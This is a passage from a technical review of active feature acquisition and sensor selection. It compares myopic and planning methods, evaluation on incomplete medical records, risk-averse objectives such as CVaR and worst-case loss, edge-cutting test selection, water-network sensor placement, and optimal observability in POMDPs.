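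A method called AACO looks ahead without reinforcement learning. It finds the past cases most similar to the current one on the features measured so far, then works out which further set of features would have given the best predictions for those cases, after allowing for acquisition cost. The system measures one feature from that set and repeats the search with the new value.

The simplest alternative is to choose a fixed set of features in advance and measure them for everyone. Li and Oliva describe this as a "stubborn" special case of AFA. A decision tree is another special case, since the feature it uses at each branch depends on the values of the features used earlier.

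### How the methods compare

Schütz and colleagues tested all these approaches on 13 datasets. Four were synthetic. The others included handwritten digits, photographs, bank marketing, particle physics and several sets of medical records, with between 240 and 78,038 training examples. For the main comparison, they gave every method the same separately trained classifier, so that a method could do well only by choosing better features. They measured accuracy, or the F1 score when some classes were much rarer than others.

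With a soft budget, the myopic methods were often among the best. AACO had a clear advantage on three datasets: an HIV drug trial, images of clothing, and a synthetic problem designed to defeat myopic rules. Reinforcement learning generally did worse than AACO, and several versions of it gave very different results between runs, though one of these did well at predicting deaths in intensive care.

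With a hard budget, planning ahead helped less. A fixed set of features ranked among the top methods on the diabetes, bank marketing and intensive care data, but choosing case by case was much better on the drug trial, the clothing images and one of the synthetic problems. A designer should therefore try a fixed set first, since it takes little compute to train and may do just as well. A fixed set is also easier to check for blind spots, because the system has the same features in every case.

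Reinforcement learning does most of its computation during training, while AACO repeats its search for every measurement. Schütz and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate AACO's choices. The network was much faster in use, but its choices differed from AACO's on some datasets.

### A feature that only shows where to look

Asking a patient where it hurts may reveal nothing about whether a bone is broken, but it shows which limb to X-ray. CUBE-NM, the synthetic problem on which myopic rules fail, has the same structure. Each case belongs to one of eight classes, and its features form *n* blocks of ten. Only one block is active, and the features in all the others read 0.5 regardless of the class. A separate *context feature* gives the number of the active block. This feature is independent of the class, so by itself it provides no information about the class.

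The best policy buys the context feature first and then searches the active block. One well-chosen feature there identifies the class immediately in one case out of eight. In two cases out of eight it leaves two classes, which one more purchase separates. In the other five it leaves five classes. A second purchase identifies two of these, and a third settles the remaining three. The average within the block is

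1 + (2/8) × 1 + (5/8) × (1 + 3/5) = 2.25,

and the context feature brings the total to 3.25.

The myopic rule avoids the context feature because every block contains features with a little information about the label. It buys a feature in one block, and if that reads 0.5, it tries the same position in the next block. It continues until it finds a different reading or runs out of blocks. If the active block has a different reading at that position with probability *p*, this takes on average

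*p*(*n* + 1)/2 + (1 − *p*)*n*

purchases. In the first round *p* is 3/8, so with three blocks the rule buys 2.6 features to learn one fact about the active block. Adding up the rounds gives an average of 13(2*n* + 1)/16 purchases.

| Number of blocks | Myopic rule, average | Best policy, average | Myopic rule, worst case | Best policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
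| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 | 15 | 4 |

(The paper's main text swaps the two averages in the three-block case, but its formula and proof match the version here.) With a strict limit of four measurements, the best policy always identifies the class, while the myopic rule often uses all four without identifying it.

Methods that can plan ahead did not always find this policy. In the tests with five blocks, one reinforcement learning method acquired the context feature consistently, though not always first, and another never acquired it. AACO beat the myopic methods without acquiring it. AACO chooses a set of features and first acquires the one that most improves the prediction by itself, and the context feature alone doesn't improve the prediction at all.

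Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition*, proved that the difficulty is not specific to information-based scores. They considered *d* yes-or-no features and an indicator that shows which of them equals the label. Measuring the indicator and then the feature it identifies takes two measurements, but the myopic rule takes 3 − 1/*d* on average. Any score that depends only on how one feature relates to the label, averaged over the other unmeasured features, will fail to choose the indicator first. Their method, SEFA, scores each feature across many sampled possibilities for the unmeasured ones.

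The SEFA paper also criticises information as a measure of progress, because a system can gain it by ruling out classes that were already unlikely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have lower entropy than 70%, 15% and 15%, but only the second set has a single most likely class. SEFA therefore gives more weight to the likelier classes. This makes sense for accuracy but can be wrong for safety. If the three classes are indigestion, a strained muscle and a heart attack, a doctor may well prefer the first set, which rules out a heart attack, to the second, which leaves a 15% chance of one.

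### Two refinements from 2026

Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, look for a way to plan ahead without the instability of reinforcement learning. They train a separate network for each number of purchases left. The first network, *Q*₁, predicts the loss after buying feature *a* and then stopping. Each later network learns from the one before it:

*Q*ᵣ(*x*_S, *a*) ≈ E[ min_b *Q*ᵣ₋₁(*x*_S, *x*ₐ, *b*) ].

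So *Q*₂ estimates the loss after measuring feature *a* and then the best next feature *b*. Each step trains a model on an ordinary prediction task with fixed targets, which is easier than training an agent whose targets change as it learns.

Feng and colleagues compared planning with using *Q*₁ for every measurement. On their own 12-feature problem with a context feature, planning raised accuracy after two measurements from 64.1% to 69.0%. On clothing images reduced to 20 pixels, it raised accuracy after four measurements from 39.6% to 49.8%. On particle physics data, planning lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point with two or four measurements and raised it by about one point with eight or sixteen. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because on the clothing images *Q*₁ alone was hardly better than choosing pixels at random (52.6% against 52.4%, averaged over five budgets).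 They did not test the new method against AACO or other recent methods.

Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, asks how much a myopic rule can lose. The rule in question subtracts the cost instead of dividing by it. It buys the feature with the highest EIG − λ*c*ₐ, where λ is a price in information per unit of cost, and stops when no score is positive. Bingham proved that its shortfall in information, compared with the best policy under a hard budget *B*, is at most

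λ(*B* − average spending) + Δ.

The first term is the unspent budget at price λ. The second, Δ, is how far the rule falls short of the best policy with the same price and no budget limit. Δ was zero in 97.3% of 600 small random problems with four to six features. Dividing by cost led to the same purchases every time.

That result is reassuring only for problems without strong complements. Bingham's own counterexample is a pair of features like the two railway sensors, where the rule acquires neither, however large Δ becomes. Randomly generated problems are unlikely to contain many such pairs, but engineered systems may well contain many.

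Stopping too soon is also a problem in larger experiments. On hospital records with 21 possible diagnoses, Bingham found that seven of nine established methods usually stopped almost at once and guessed from how common each diagnosis was. One likely reason is that no single test provided enough information to justify its price, but Bingham did not check this for each method. Bingham's rule kept buying tests on the hospital records, but on the intensive care data it stopped after spending $22 of a possible $74 and reached an F1 score of 0.625, compared with 0.671 for buying everything.

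### What the standard setting assumes

In most AFA research, the training data contain every candidate feature for every case, so the computer simulates acquiring a feature by uncovering a value already recorded. Reinforcement learning needs these values for its episodes, AACO for its past cases, and the myopic methods to estimate information. If a sensor has never been installed, it has no recorded values, and none of these methods can estimate what it would contribute. Aronsson and colleagues mention a small body of work in which the system must also acquire features during training, but even then it can acquire only features that are available to measure.

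AFA alone therefore cannot decide at design time which new sensor to add. Someone first has to suspect that a sensor would help and collect readings from it. For example, if a company fits siren detectors to a few test vehicles, an AFA policy can learn from those recordings when to consult the detector. If the policy seldom uses a sensor, that alone doesn't justify removing it, because the sensor may be essential for detecting a rare hazard.

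The usual objective also counts all errors equally. In the chest pain example, the policy stops after a negative blood test, and so misses one heart attack in ten, because a missed heart attack has the same loss as a false alarm. If a missed heart attack counted as ten false alarms, stopping would have an expected loss of 0.27, and the policy would order angiography. Schütz and colleagues used a training loss that gives rare classes more weight, but rare classes are not necessarily dangerous.

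Most tests also give every feature the same cost. Schütz and colleagues included one exception, a synthetic problem with ten features and ten equally informative copies that cost twice as much. They examined which features four methods acquired on this problem, and only one method consistently chose the lower-cost versions at every budget.

Finally, the results are averages over all cases. Emergency vehicles are so rare at the junction that a siren reading can prevent at most 0.01 errors on average. If training penalizes each reading by more than 0.01 errors, a policy trained on average error will never take one, so it will drive on in front of every ambulance while still being right at 99% of junctions.

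### Testing a policy on incomplete records

Real records rarely contain every feature, because doctors order tests only for patients who seem to need them. A new policy would order tests for different patients, so its performance on these records may not show how well it would work in practice.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are sweating. Doctors tested 90% of the sweating patients and 10% of the others, so 180 sweating patients and 80 others have a recorded result. A designer wants to know how often a policy of testing everyone would give the wrong diagnosis. Among the recorded cases, the policy's diagnosis is wrong for 20% of the sweating patients and 5% of the others, or 40 errors in 260 cases. This suggests an error rate of about 15%, but the true rate is 8%. The estimate is too high because sweating patients make up 69% of the complete records and only 20% of all patients.

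The designer can correct this with *inverse probability weighting*, which counts each recorded case in inverse proportion to its chance of having a record. A sweating patient then counts as 1/0.9 patients and any other patient as 10. The weighted number of errors is 36/0.9 + 4/0.1 = 80 per 1,000, which is the right answer. For a sequence of purchases, the weight is the product, over all steps, of

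probability that the new policy takes this action / probability that the doctors took it.

AFA researchers have often used simpler methods. Some stop the policy from acquiring any feature missing from the records, which forces it to decide without a test it would have had. Others fill in missing features with the average value, so the policy never receives an abnormal result that the doctors did not test for. Von Kleist and colleagues tested both methods, and a third that uses only complete records, on synthetic data for which they knew the true answer. None of the three reliably gave the right answer. Their own method also blocks unavailable features, but uses weights to correct for the blocking. It needed less data than earlier weighting methods to evaluate a policy that acquired each feature half the time.

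Whether weighting works depends on why values are missing. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard distinctions. If values are missing purely by chance, the complete records are representative and need no weights. If the chance depends only on recorded facts, such as sweating, weights can correct for it. But a doctor may order a test because the patient looks pale, without writing that down. Weights based on the records are then wrong, and the designer needs further assumptions about how the doctors decided. Most of these methods also assume that a test does not change the patient's condition, but angiography can.

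The timing of tests can also make an evaluation misleading. Bingham let the policy request any test that a patient received during a hospital stay, but doctors may have ordered some of those tests only because of what they learned in the meantime. Bingham calls this an "oracle-availability" setting and recommends that clinical evaluations instead fix a decision time and offer only the tests available by then.

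Weighting also requires *positivity*, meaning that the doctors must sometimes have taken each action the new policy would take in the same circumstances. If they never tested patients who were not sweating, the records contain no test results for those patients to weight. In one of von Kleist and colleagues' experiments, only 0.007% of records were complete, and no weighting method could accurately evaluate a policy that acquired every feature. Positivity is most likely to fail where doctors themselves have a blind spot. They don't order the test because nothing seems wrong, so the records don't show what it would have found.

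## How can these methods be aimed at dangerous distinctions?

Expected information gain and average accuracy give a missed ambulance no more weight than a needless stop. A designer who considers the missed ambulance worse has to change the objective. The designer can, from roughly least to most strict, weight errors by harm, ask only whether the planned action is unacceptable, penalise the worst outcomes, limit the probability of harm, or minimise the worst case.

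The same sensor can score differently under these objectives. The two imperfect siren detectors from the junction example illustrate this, assuming the same rate of emergency vehicles and the same losses as before. The *insensitive* detector misses 10% of emergency vehicles, and the *oversensitive* one gives a false alarm at 10% of junctions with no emergency vehicle.

| Option | Average loss | Average over the worst 1% | Probability of a crash | Worst case |
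|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor, always drive on | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| No sensor, always yield | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Insensitive detector | 1.02 | 101.8 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Oversensitive detector | 0.22 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

### Weighting errors by harm

The mildest change is to give each mistake its own loss *L*(*a*, *s*), for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and choose the observation *O* that minimises

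Σₒ *P*(*o*) minₐ Σₛ *P*(*s* | *o*) *L*(*a*, *s*) + cost of *O*.

Value of information already works this way if its utilities are realistic. The change matters for methods that count errors or bits.

The designer needs the probability of each situation and a judgement about how many delays are as bad as one crash. Exaggerating the loss from a crash as a margin of safety can make a useful sensor worthless. If the designer doubles that loss to 2,000, a vehicle with the insensitive detector yields even when the detector is silent, because the remaining 0.1% risk now has an expected loss of 2.02, against 2 for yielding. The vehicle then yields at every junction, as it would with no detector.

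### Asking whether the planned action is unacceptable

A designer who can't put a number on harm may still know which actions are unacceptable. Let *Z* be 1 if the action the system plans to take is unacceptable in the true situation, and 0 otherwise. The score of an observation is then

H(*Z*) − E[H(*Z* | *o*)],

the expected information gain about *Z* alone. For a vehicle that plans to drive on, this is the same as making the emergency vehicle the only target. For a vehicle that plans to yield, *Z* is always 0 and every sensor scores 0, including a siren sensor that would save 1.98 per junction in delays. So this target credits an observation only for making the system safer.

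It treats all unacceptable actions alike, whether they would scratch a bumper or kill somebody. Because it measures information, it still ranks the insensitive detector above the oversensitive one. It also doesn't identify a better action. A vehicle may learn that it must not drive on, but not whether it should stop or pull over.

### Guarding against the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share β of outcomes. A standard formula for it is

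CVaR_β = minₜ { *t* + E[max(loss − *t*, 0)] / β },

where the best *t* is the loss at which the worst share begins. With the insensitive detector and β = 1%, the worst outcomes are the junctions with an emergency vehicle. The vehicle crashes at a tenth of these and yields at the rest, so CVaR is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 2 = 101.8. If only this detector is for sale, a designer who minimises average loss buys it, while one who minimises CVaR leaves it in the shop and has the vehicle always yield. That caution adds 0.98 to the average loss per junction.

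CVaR depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. A record of 1,000 junctions with the insensitive detector has a 37% chance of containing no crashes, in which case the estimated CVaR would be at most 2. Raising β to 10% lowers the true CVaR from 101.8 to 10.2, because the average then includes many junctions where nothing happened.

A hard limit on harm takes the form

minimise average loss, subject to *P*(the chosen action is unacceptable) ≤ δ.

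This can lower the average reward, as it does in the tiger problem. Under the policy with the best long-run reward, the agent opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and it finds the tiger behind about 3% of the doors it opens. To get below 0.1%, it needs a lead of four sounds, which reduces the average reward per step from 1.08 to 0.63, counting each listen and each opened door as one step.

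The limit ignores how bad the harm is, and there may be no policy that can meet it with the available observations. It can also permit the behaviour that the designer wants to prevent. If emergency vehicles come at one junction in 2,000, a vehicle that drives on in front of all of them still meets a limit of 0.1%. The designer can avoid this by limiting the probability of an unacceptable action *given that an emergency vehicle is coming*, which doesn't depend on how rare emergency vehicles are.

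The strictest objective minimises the worst case:

min over designs of max over situations of the loss.

The worst-case objective needs no probabilities, only the losses and a complete list of situations. But making the worst case rarer doesn't improve the score unless it is ruled out entirely. If a vehicle drives on whenever its ambulance detector is silent, a detector that misses one ambulance in a million has the same worst case as one that misses them all. In the tiger problem, an agent that follows this objective never opens a door, because no amount of listening can rule out that the tiger is behind it. The agent keeps listening and loses 1 per step forever.

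### Separating only what calls for different actions

Changing the objective doesn't by itself help a myopic rule to find observations that are valuable only together. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, devised a score that does, called *equivalence class edge cutting*. It works as follows:

1. List the *hypotheses*, the situations that might be the true one, and sort them into classes that call for the same action.
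2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, with weight *P*(*h*) × *P*(*h*′).
3. A test result cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.
4. Run the test with the highest expected weight of edges cut per unit of cost, and repeat until no edges remain.

Once every edge is gone, all the remaining hypotheses call for the same action, and the system can act without knowing which is true.

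Suppose a vehicle on a fast road is in one of four possible situations. In three of them, each with probability 0.33, it can keep driving, and stopping needlessly would be dangerous. In the fourth, with probability 0.01, it must stop. Three edges each join a harmless situation to the dangerous one with weight 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.0033, for a total weight of 0.0099.

| Test | Expected information gain | Expected edge weight cut |
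|---|---|---|
| Isolates one harmless situation | 0.915 bits | 0.0055 |
| Isolates the dangerous situation | 0.081 bits | 0.0099 |

The test for the dangerous situation cuts all three edges whatever its result, removing a total weight of 0.0099. The test for a harmless situation cuts all three if it is positive but only one if it is negative, so on average it removes 0.33 × 0.0099 + 0.67 × 0.0033 = 0.0055. Information gain scores the harmless-situation test about eleven times higher, even though only the other test always shows whether the situation is dangerous.

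Golovin and colleagues give a larger version, with *n* equally likely hypotheses of which one calls for a different action. One test is enough, but choosing tests to eliminate as much probability as possible may take *n*/2 tests on average. Choosing tests for their information about the classes instead of the hypotheses fixes this example but not others. The researchers constructed cases where both that rule and myopic value of information use on the order of *n*/log *n* times as many tests as the best policy.

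The two railway sensors, each useless without the other, show why. The two sets of points have four equally likely combinations, two matching and two mismatched, and four edges join each matching combination to each mismatched one. Either sensor alone rules out two combinations and cuts three of the four edges. The first sensor therefore gets credit under edge cutting but none under value of information. The other sensor then cuts the last edge.

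The expected weight that a test cuts never rises as other results come in, a property called *adaptive submodularity*. This is what makes greedy choice safe, and it gives the guarantee

cost of edge cutting ≤ (2 ln(1/*p*_min) + 1) × cost of the best policy,

where *p*_min is the probability of the rarest hypothesis and both costs are averages. If *p*_min is 0.01, the factor is 10.2. If the designer adds a hazard with a probability of one in a million, it rises only to 28.6. These are upper limits, and the actual cost may be much closer to the best.

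*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when tests are noisy, some edges may remain even after the system has run every test. Golovin and colleagues therefore group complete sets of test results, instead of situations, by the action with the lowest expected loss. The system stops when further tests could not change its decision. In a simulated experiment to identify which of four economic theories described a person's choices, a fast approximation of edge cutting beat information gain, while myopic value of information did worse than choosing tests at random. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation.

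Edge cutting weights edges by probability, not by harm. Suppose the road is clear with probability 0.99, has a pothole that calls for slowing down with probability 0.009, and has a child on it with probability 0.001. A test for the pothole cuts an expected weight of 0.0089 and a test for the child cuts 0.0010, no matter how much worse it is to hit the child. If the system runs noise-free tests until no edge remains, the weighting affects only the order of the tests. If time or money runs out first, the remaining edges will probably be those that connect to the rarest hazards.

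A designer could multiply each weight by the harm from confusing the two situations, but the proof covers only weights that are products of probabilities. The designer could instead run the method with inflated probabilities for the dangerous situations. The guarantee then holds for the average cost under those probabilities, so the system may spend more than necessary on ordinary cases.

### When a situation allows several actions

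Edge cutting assumes that each situation belongs to one class, but often several actions are acceptable in the same situation. In the earlier example of three situations, every pair shares an acceptable action, but no action suits all three. A designer who draws edges only between situations without a common action would draw none, and the system would stop testing too soon.

*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) replaces edges with *hyperedges*, groups of *k* situations with no acceptable action in common. *k* never needs to exceed the largest number of actions acceptable in any one situation plus one. Each situation here allows two actions, so *k* is 3. The three situations form one hyperedge, and a test that separates any of them from the other two cuts it. The paper proves that some action is acceptable in all the remaining situations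 if and only if every hyperedge has been cut. The greedy rule requires at most *k* ln(1/*p*_min) + 1 times as much testing as the best policy, or 14.8 times as much if *k* is 3 and *p*_min is 0.01.

They tested the method on a simulated search for a film, in which each question asked which of two films was closer to the one the user wanted. With eight overlapping categories, hyperedge cutting needed 6.7 questions on average to find a suitable category. Ordinary edge cutting with the same stopping rule needed 8, and myopic value of information needed 10.3. In a second task, a robot felt for an object until it could be sure of pressing a button on it. Myopic value of information did as well as hyperedge cutting in this task, probably because two or three touches were usually enough.

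The method requires noise-free tests, and its computation can grow exponentially with *k*. In the film search, the time rose from 0.03 seconds with *k* = 2 to as much as two minutes with *k* = 5. If overlap is allowed and one cautious action is acceptable everywhere, there are no hyperedges, so the method selects no observations. At the junction, it would never select a siren sensor for a vehicle that can always yield, however many needless stops this causes.

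### Where to put sensors in a water network

Engineers who protect drinking water must choose an objective when they decide where to put sensors. A city can afford sensors at only a few of its thousands of pipe junctions, and a contaminant might enter at any junction. An invented example with one sensor and three pipes shows how different objectives can favor different locations. Suppose 60% of contaminations occur in a side street and affect 100 people each, 39% occur in a district main and affect 1,000, and 1% occur in the trunk main and affect 20,000. The sensor prevents all harm from contamination in its own pipe and none elsewhere.

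| Sensor in | Contaminations detected | Average number affected | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 60% | 590 | 20,000 |
| District main | 39% | 260 | 20,000 |
| Trunk main | 1% | 450 | 1,000 |

The best pipe is different for each objective. Choosing the trunk main reduces the worst case most, but leaves 190 more people affected on average than choosing the district main. The choice between these two depends heavily on how likely the rarest event is. If 2% of contaminations occurred in the trunk main and 38% in the district main, the trunk main would be best on average too.

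Krause, Leskovec and colleagues found a similar conflict in a realistic water network with about 12,500 junctions (*Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, 2008). They simulated 3.6 million contaminations and placed 20 sensors. Without sensors, a contamination would affect 1,534 people on average.

| Objective | Contaminations detected | Reduction in people affected |
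|---|---|---|
| Detect as many as possible | 45% | 50% |
| Protect as many people as possible | 34% | 83% |
| Compromise | 42% | 78% |

Most contaminations stayed local, but a few spread through much of the network. Placing sensors to maximize the number of detections uses them on the many small events. The compromise placement lost little on either measure, so a designer who is unsure which matters more should compute the whole trade-off before choosing. In the same network, the intuitive choice of placing sensors at the junctions with the most people protected the population no better than placing them at random.

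The researchers also wrote down a worst-case objective, the least harm prevented in any contamination:

min over contaminations *i* of *R*(*A*, *i*),

where *R*(*A*, *i*) is the harm that placement *A* prevents. If a placement misses even one contamination, it scores 0. By this measure, all three placements above score 0, and so do all three pipes in the invented example. The researchers therefore proposed a smoother substitute,

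Σᵢ *P*(*i*) (1 − exp(−*R*(*A*, *i*)/τ)),

which gives most credit for improvement where a placement has so far prevented little harm. This spreads protection more evenly, but it isn't the same as avoiding a catastrophe. In the invented example it never picks the trunk main, whatever the value of τ. With a very small τ it counts detections, and with a very large τ it counts people affected on average.

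When the objective is average harm prevented, the sensors are substitutes, so the 63% guarantee applies to adding the best sensor at each step. However, if the best placement prevented 99% of the harm, one that prevented 63% would still meet the guarantee while leaving 37 times as much harm. Krause and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee that the remaining harm is within any fixed multiple of the minimum. But a designer can often calculate a tighter limit for a particular network. In a smaller network, Krause and colleagues placed ten sensors by greedy choice, which reduced the average number affected from 900 to 91, and calculated that no placement of ten could get below 74.

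The smaller network came from the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, a 2006 competition in which 15 teams submitted designs. In *The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)*, Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues (2008) declared no winner because designs that detected contamination quickly tended to detect less of it. Three of the five-sensor designs show this conflict and a problem with the scoring.

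| Design | Contaminations detected | Average number affected, detected events only |
|---|---|---|
| Dorini and colleagues | 80% | 258 |
| Berry and colleagues | 61% | 140 |
| Trachtman | 24% | 142 |

Trachtman's design, which relied on engineering judgement, missed 76% of the contaminations. Its score for the number of people affected is still close to that of Berry and colleagues' design, but this score leaves out every contamination that the sensors missed. The organisers left missed events out of the average detection time because an undetected trickle at the edge of the network would otherwise dominate it, but they acknowledged that including them would have been desirable for the number of people affected. A designer who evaluates any safety sensor only on the cases it detects will likewise overlook the harm from the cases it misses.

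The organisers also called for better ways to sample rare events with extreme effects, since a random sample is likely to miss them. Even an accurate sample of past accidents may be misleading about deliberate attacks. *Robust Sensor Placement for Detecting Adversarial Contaminations in Water Distribution Systems* (2009) notes that the competition focused on random, accidental contamination. An attacker who knows where the sensors are can choose a place they don't cover.

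### Risk-averse and adversarial designs from 2026

Recent work brings similar caution to Bayesian experimental design. Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, score a design *d* by

*J*(*d*) = *U*(*d*) − λ*V*(*d*),

where *U* is the average utility, *V* is its variance, and λ expresses how much the designer dislikes variation. In their experiments the utility is information gained. One task was to locate a source of contamination in a square area with a single sensor. The corners gave the most information on average, but very little when the source was near the opposite corner. As λ rose, the best position moved to the middle of a side and then into the interior. The variance fell substantially, for a modest loss of average information.

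In a version with a building in the way, readings from the position with the best average sometimes pointed to the wrong side of the building. The worst readings from the risk-averse position pointed to the correct side more reliably.

But for rare hazards, this penalty has the same flaw as Abdulsamad and colleagues' robust score. With λ = 0.5, a value Shen and Huan used in several experiments, a perfect siren sensor scores −0.05, which is worse than having no sensor, because variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. The formula also works with other utilities, and a designer concerned with safety should apply it to the losses from the system's actions. Shen and Huan leave CVaR and worst-case versions to future work, because estimating them efficiently is still an open problem.

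Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, apply caution to the decision. They split the facts about a case into *x*, which the designer takes as given, and *z*, which may differ from its recorded value by up to ε. The robust decision is

*a*\* = argmaxₐ min over *z*′ within ε of *z* of *U*(*a*, *x*, *z*′).

The method then chooses the observation that provides the most information about which decision is *a*\*. In medicine, *z* might be a cholesterol reading, and an observation might be another patient's treatment outcome.

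In a synthetic test with three possible decisions, the researchers compared the robust method with five others, including a non-robust version that seeks information about the best decision without allowing for changes in *z*. When they perturbed *z*, the robust method had the best results on average, in the worst case and over the worst 10% of outcomes. Without perturbations, the non-robust version picked the best decision more often. On records of osteoarthritis patients, where the decision was when to schedule the next visit, the robust method matched or beat the others under moderate perturbations.

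The main comparisons used the same ε for choosing observations and for testing, which favours the robust method. When the researchers varied the two separately, a small ε did best under small perturbations and a medium one under larger perturbations. On the osteoarthritis records, a very large ε made the results worse, because the method then guarded against changes so extreme that they obscured the useful differences between decisions. The designer also has to know which facts might vary, because the method protects against an inaccurate cholesterol reading but not against a condition nobody thought to include.

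### How much depends on the rate of a rare harm

Suppose a designer evaluating the insensitive detector assumes that an emergency vehicle appears at 0.1% of junctions, when the true rate is 1%.

| Measure | At the assumed rate | At the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 10.2 | 101.8 |
| Probability of a crash | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Share of emergency vehicles missed | 10% | 10% |
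| Worst case | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The average loss, CVaR and the probability of a crash are all wrong by a factor of ten. The detector's estimated probability of a crash is well below the limit of 0.05%, but the actual probability on the road is twice that limit. Stricter objectives don't protect against this error if they use the same rate.

The share of emergency vehicles missed stays the same and is also easier to check. By the rule of three, about 300 encounters with emergency vehicles and no misses would show, at 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most 1% of them. At the true rate, the vehicle being tested would have to pass about 30,000 junctions to meet that many, but the designer can stage the encounters on a test track, as long as they resemble real ones. The designer still has to decide what share of misses is acceptable. That decision does depend on how often the hazard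 occurs, because a limit that is sensible for ambulances may be far too strict for a hazard that occurs once in ten million junctions.

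## Can a set of sensors be proved sufficient?

A designer with a complete model of the world can start from the performance the system must achieve and search for the smallest set of observations that makes it possible. If the search succeeds, it proves either that some policy meets the requirement with those observations or that no policy can do so within the budget.

Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, call this the *optimal observability problem*. The designer supplies a model of the states, actions and transition probabilities, a budget *B* and a cost threshold τ. The question is whether there is a function

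obs: states → {1, …, *B*}

such that an agent that receives only obs(*s*) in state *s* can reach its goal at an expected cost of at most τ. (The agent always recognises the goal itself.) States with the same number look the same to the agent, so the designer is choosing which states to alias.

### Two sensors on a grid

In the paper's opening example, an agent starts in a random cell of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner, moving one cell per step. The table gives the fewest steps from each cell.

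| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle row | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 2 | 1 | Goal |

The eight numbers add up to 18, so an agent that always knew its position would average 18/8 = 2.25 steps. An agent with only two sensors can achieve the same average if the designer puts them in the two cells above the goal. The agent moves right until a sensor detects it, and then moves down. If it starts in the bottom row, it reaches the goal just by moving right.

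Two sensors are enough because moving right is a best move in all six of the other cells. The agent can't tell those six apart, but it only needs to distinguish them from the right-hand column, where moving right doesn't bring it closer to the goal. By symmetry, sensors in the two cells to the left of the goal work equally well if the agent moves down by default.

Every other pair of positions is worse. With sensors in the top middle and top right cells, Konsta and colleagues put the best average at 2.75 steps. The six cells without sensors include the one directly above the goal, where the agent must move down, and two in the bottom row, where it must move right. An agent that has no memory and always makes the same move in these cells will push against a wall forever if it starts in some of them. If it picks its moves at random, it needs at least about 3.4 steps on average. An agent with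 memory can try down, right, right and down, in that order. By a direct count, this averages 2.5 steps, which is slightly better than the paper's figure but still worse than 2.25.

### Knowing the distance but not the direction

The paper's running example is a line of five cells with the goal in the middle. The agent starts in one of the other four and moves left or right. If every move succeeds, an agent that knows its position averages 1.5 steps to the goal.

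Suppose the designer can choose between two observations. One shows how far the agent is from the goal (one cell or two), and the other shows which side of the goal the agent is on. Each divides the four cells into two pairs, so each provides exactly 1 bit of information about the agent's position, but the average number of steps is very different.

| Agent | Observes distance | Observes side |
|---|---|---|
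| No memory, fixed moves | Never arrives from some cells | 1.5 |
| No memory, random moves | 5 | 1.5 |
| Memory | 2.25 | 1.5 |

An agent that observes only its distance from the goal gets the same reading on either side of it. If its fixed rule is to move right when the goal is one cell away, it reaches the goal from the left but moves away from it if it starts on the right. An agent with memory can try one direction and turn round if the distance doesn't shrink.

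For agents with fixed moves and no memory, a designer has a simple way to find the fewest observations that let the agent perform as well as it would with full observation. The designer takes an optimal policy that uses as few different actions as possible and assigns the same observation to all states where the policy takes the same action. The line and the grid each need two observations at any size, and a maze in the paper needs four.

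The number of physical sensors can be much larger. If each sensor can identify only one cell, matching full observation takes 14 sensors on a 15-by-15 grid and 96 on a line of 193 cells. Konsta and colleagues treat this as a separate *sensor selection problem*.

### How hard the problem is

If the agent may use unlimited memory, the optimal observability problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model. Researchers already knew that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy meets a cost threshold when the observations are fixed. Konsta and colleagues proved their result by turning that problem into a choice of sensors. They tag each action with one of the original observations and give any action with the wrong tag an infinite cost. They also add a starting state for each observation, which prevents the designer from merging two of them. Only the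 original set of observations then keeps the cost finite, so an algorithm that could choose sensors could also decide the fixed-observation problem, which is impossible.

If the system has no memory and always takes the same action for a given observation, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution assigns an observation to each state and an action to each observation. A computer can check it quickly, because once the actions are fixed, the expected costs follow from a set of linear equations. But no known algorithm finds a solution efficiently in every case.

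If a memoryless agent may also choose at random, the probabilities become unknowns. Let *y*(*s*, *o*) be 1 if state *s* produces observation *o* and 0 otherwise, and let *x*(*o*, *a*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* after observing *o*. The expected number of steps from *s* is then

*r*(*s*) = 1 + Σₒ *y*(*s*, *o*) Σₐ *x*(*o*, *a*) Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *r*(*s*′),

with *r* = 0 at the goal. The question is whether any values of *x* and *y* bring the average of *r* over the starting states down to τ. Mathematicians have general procedures for deciding whether polynomial equations like these have a solution in real numbers. The procedures put the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow much faster.

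### From hundreds of states to a hundred thousand

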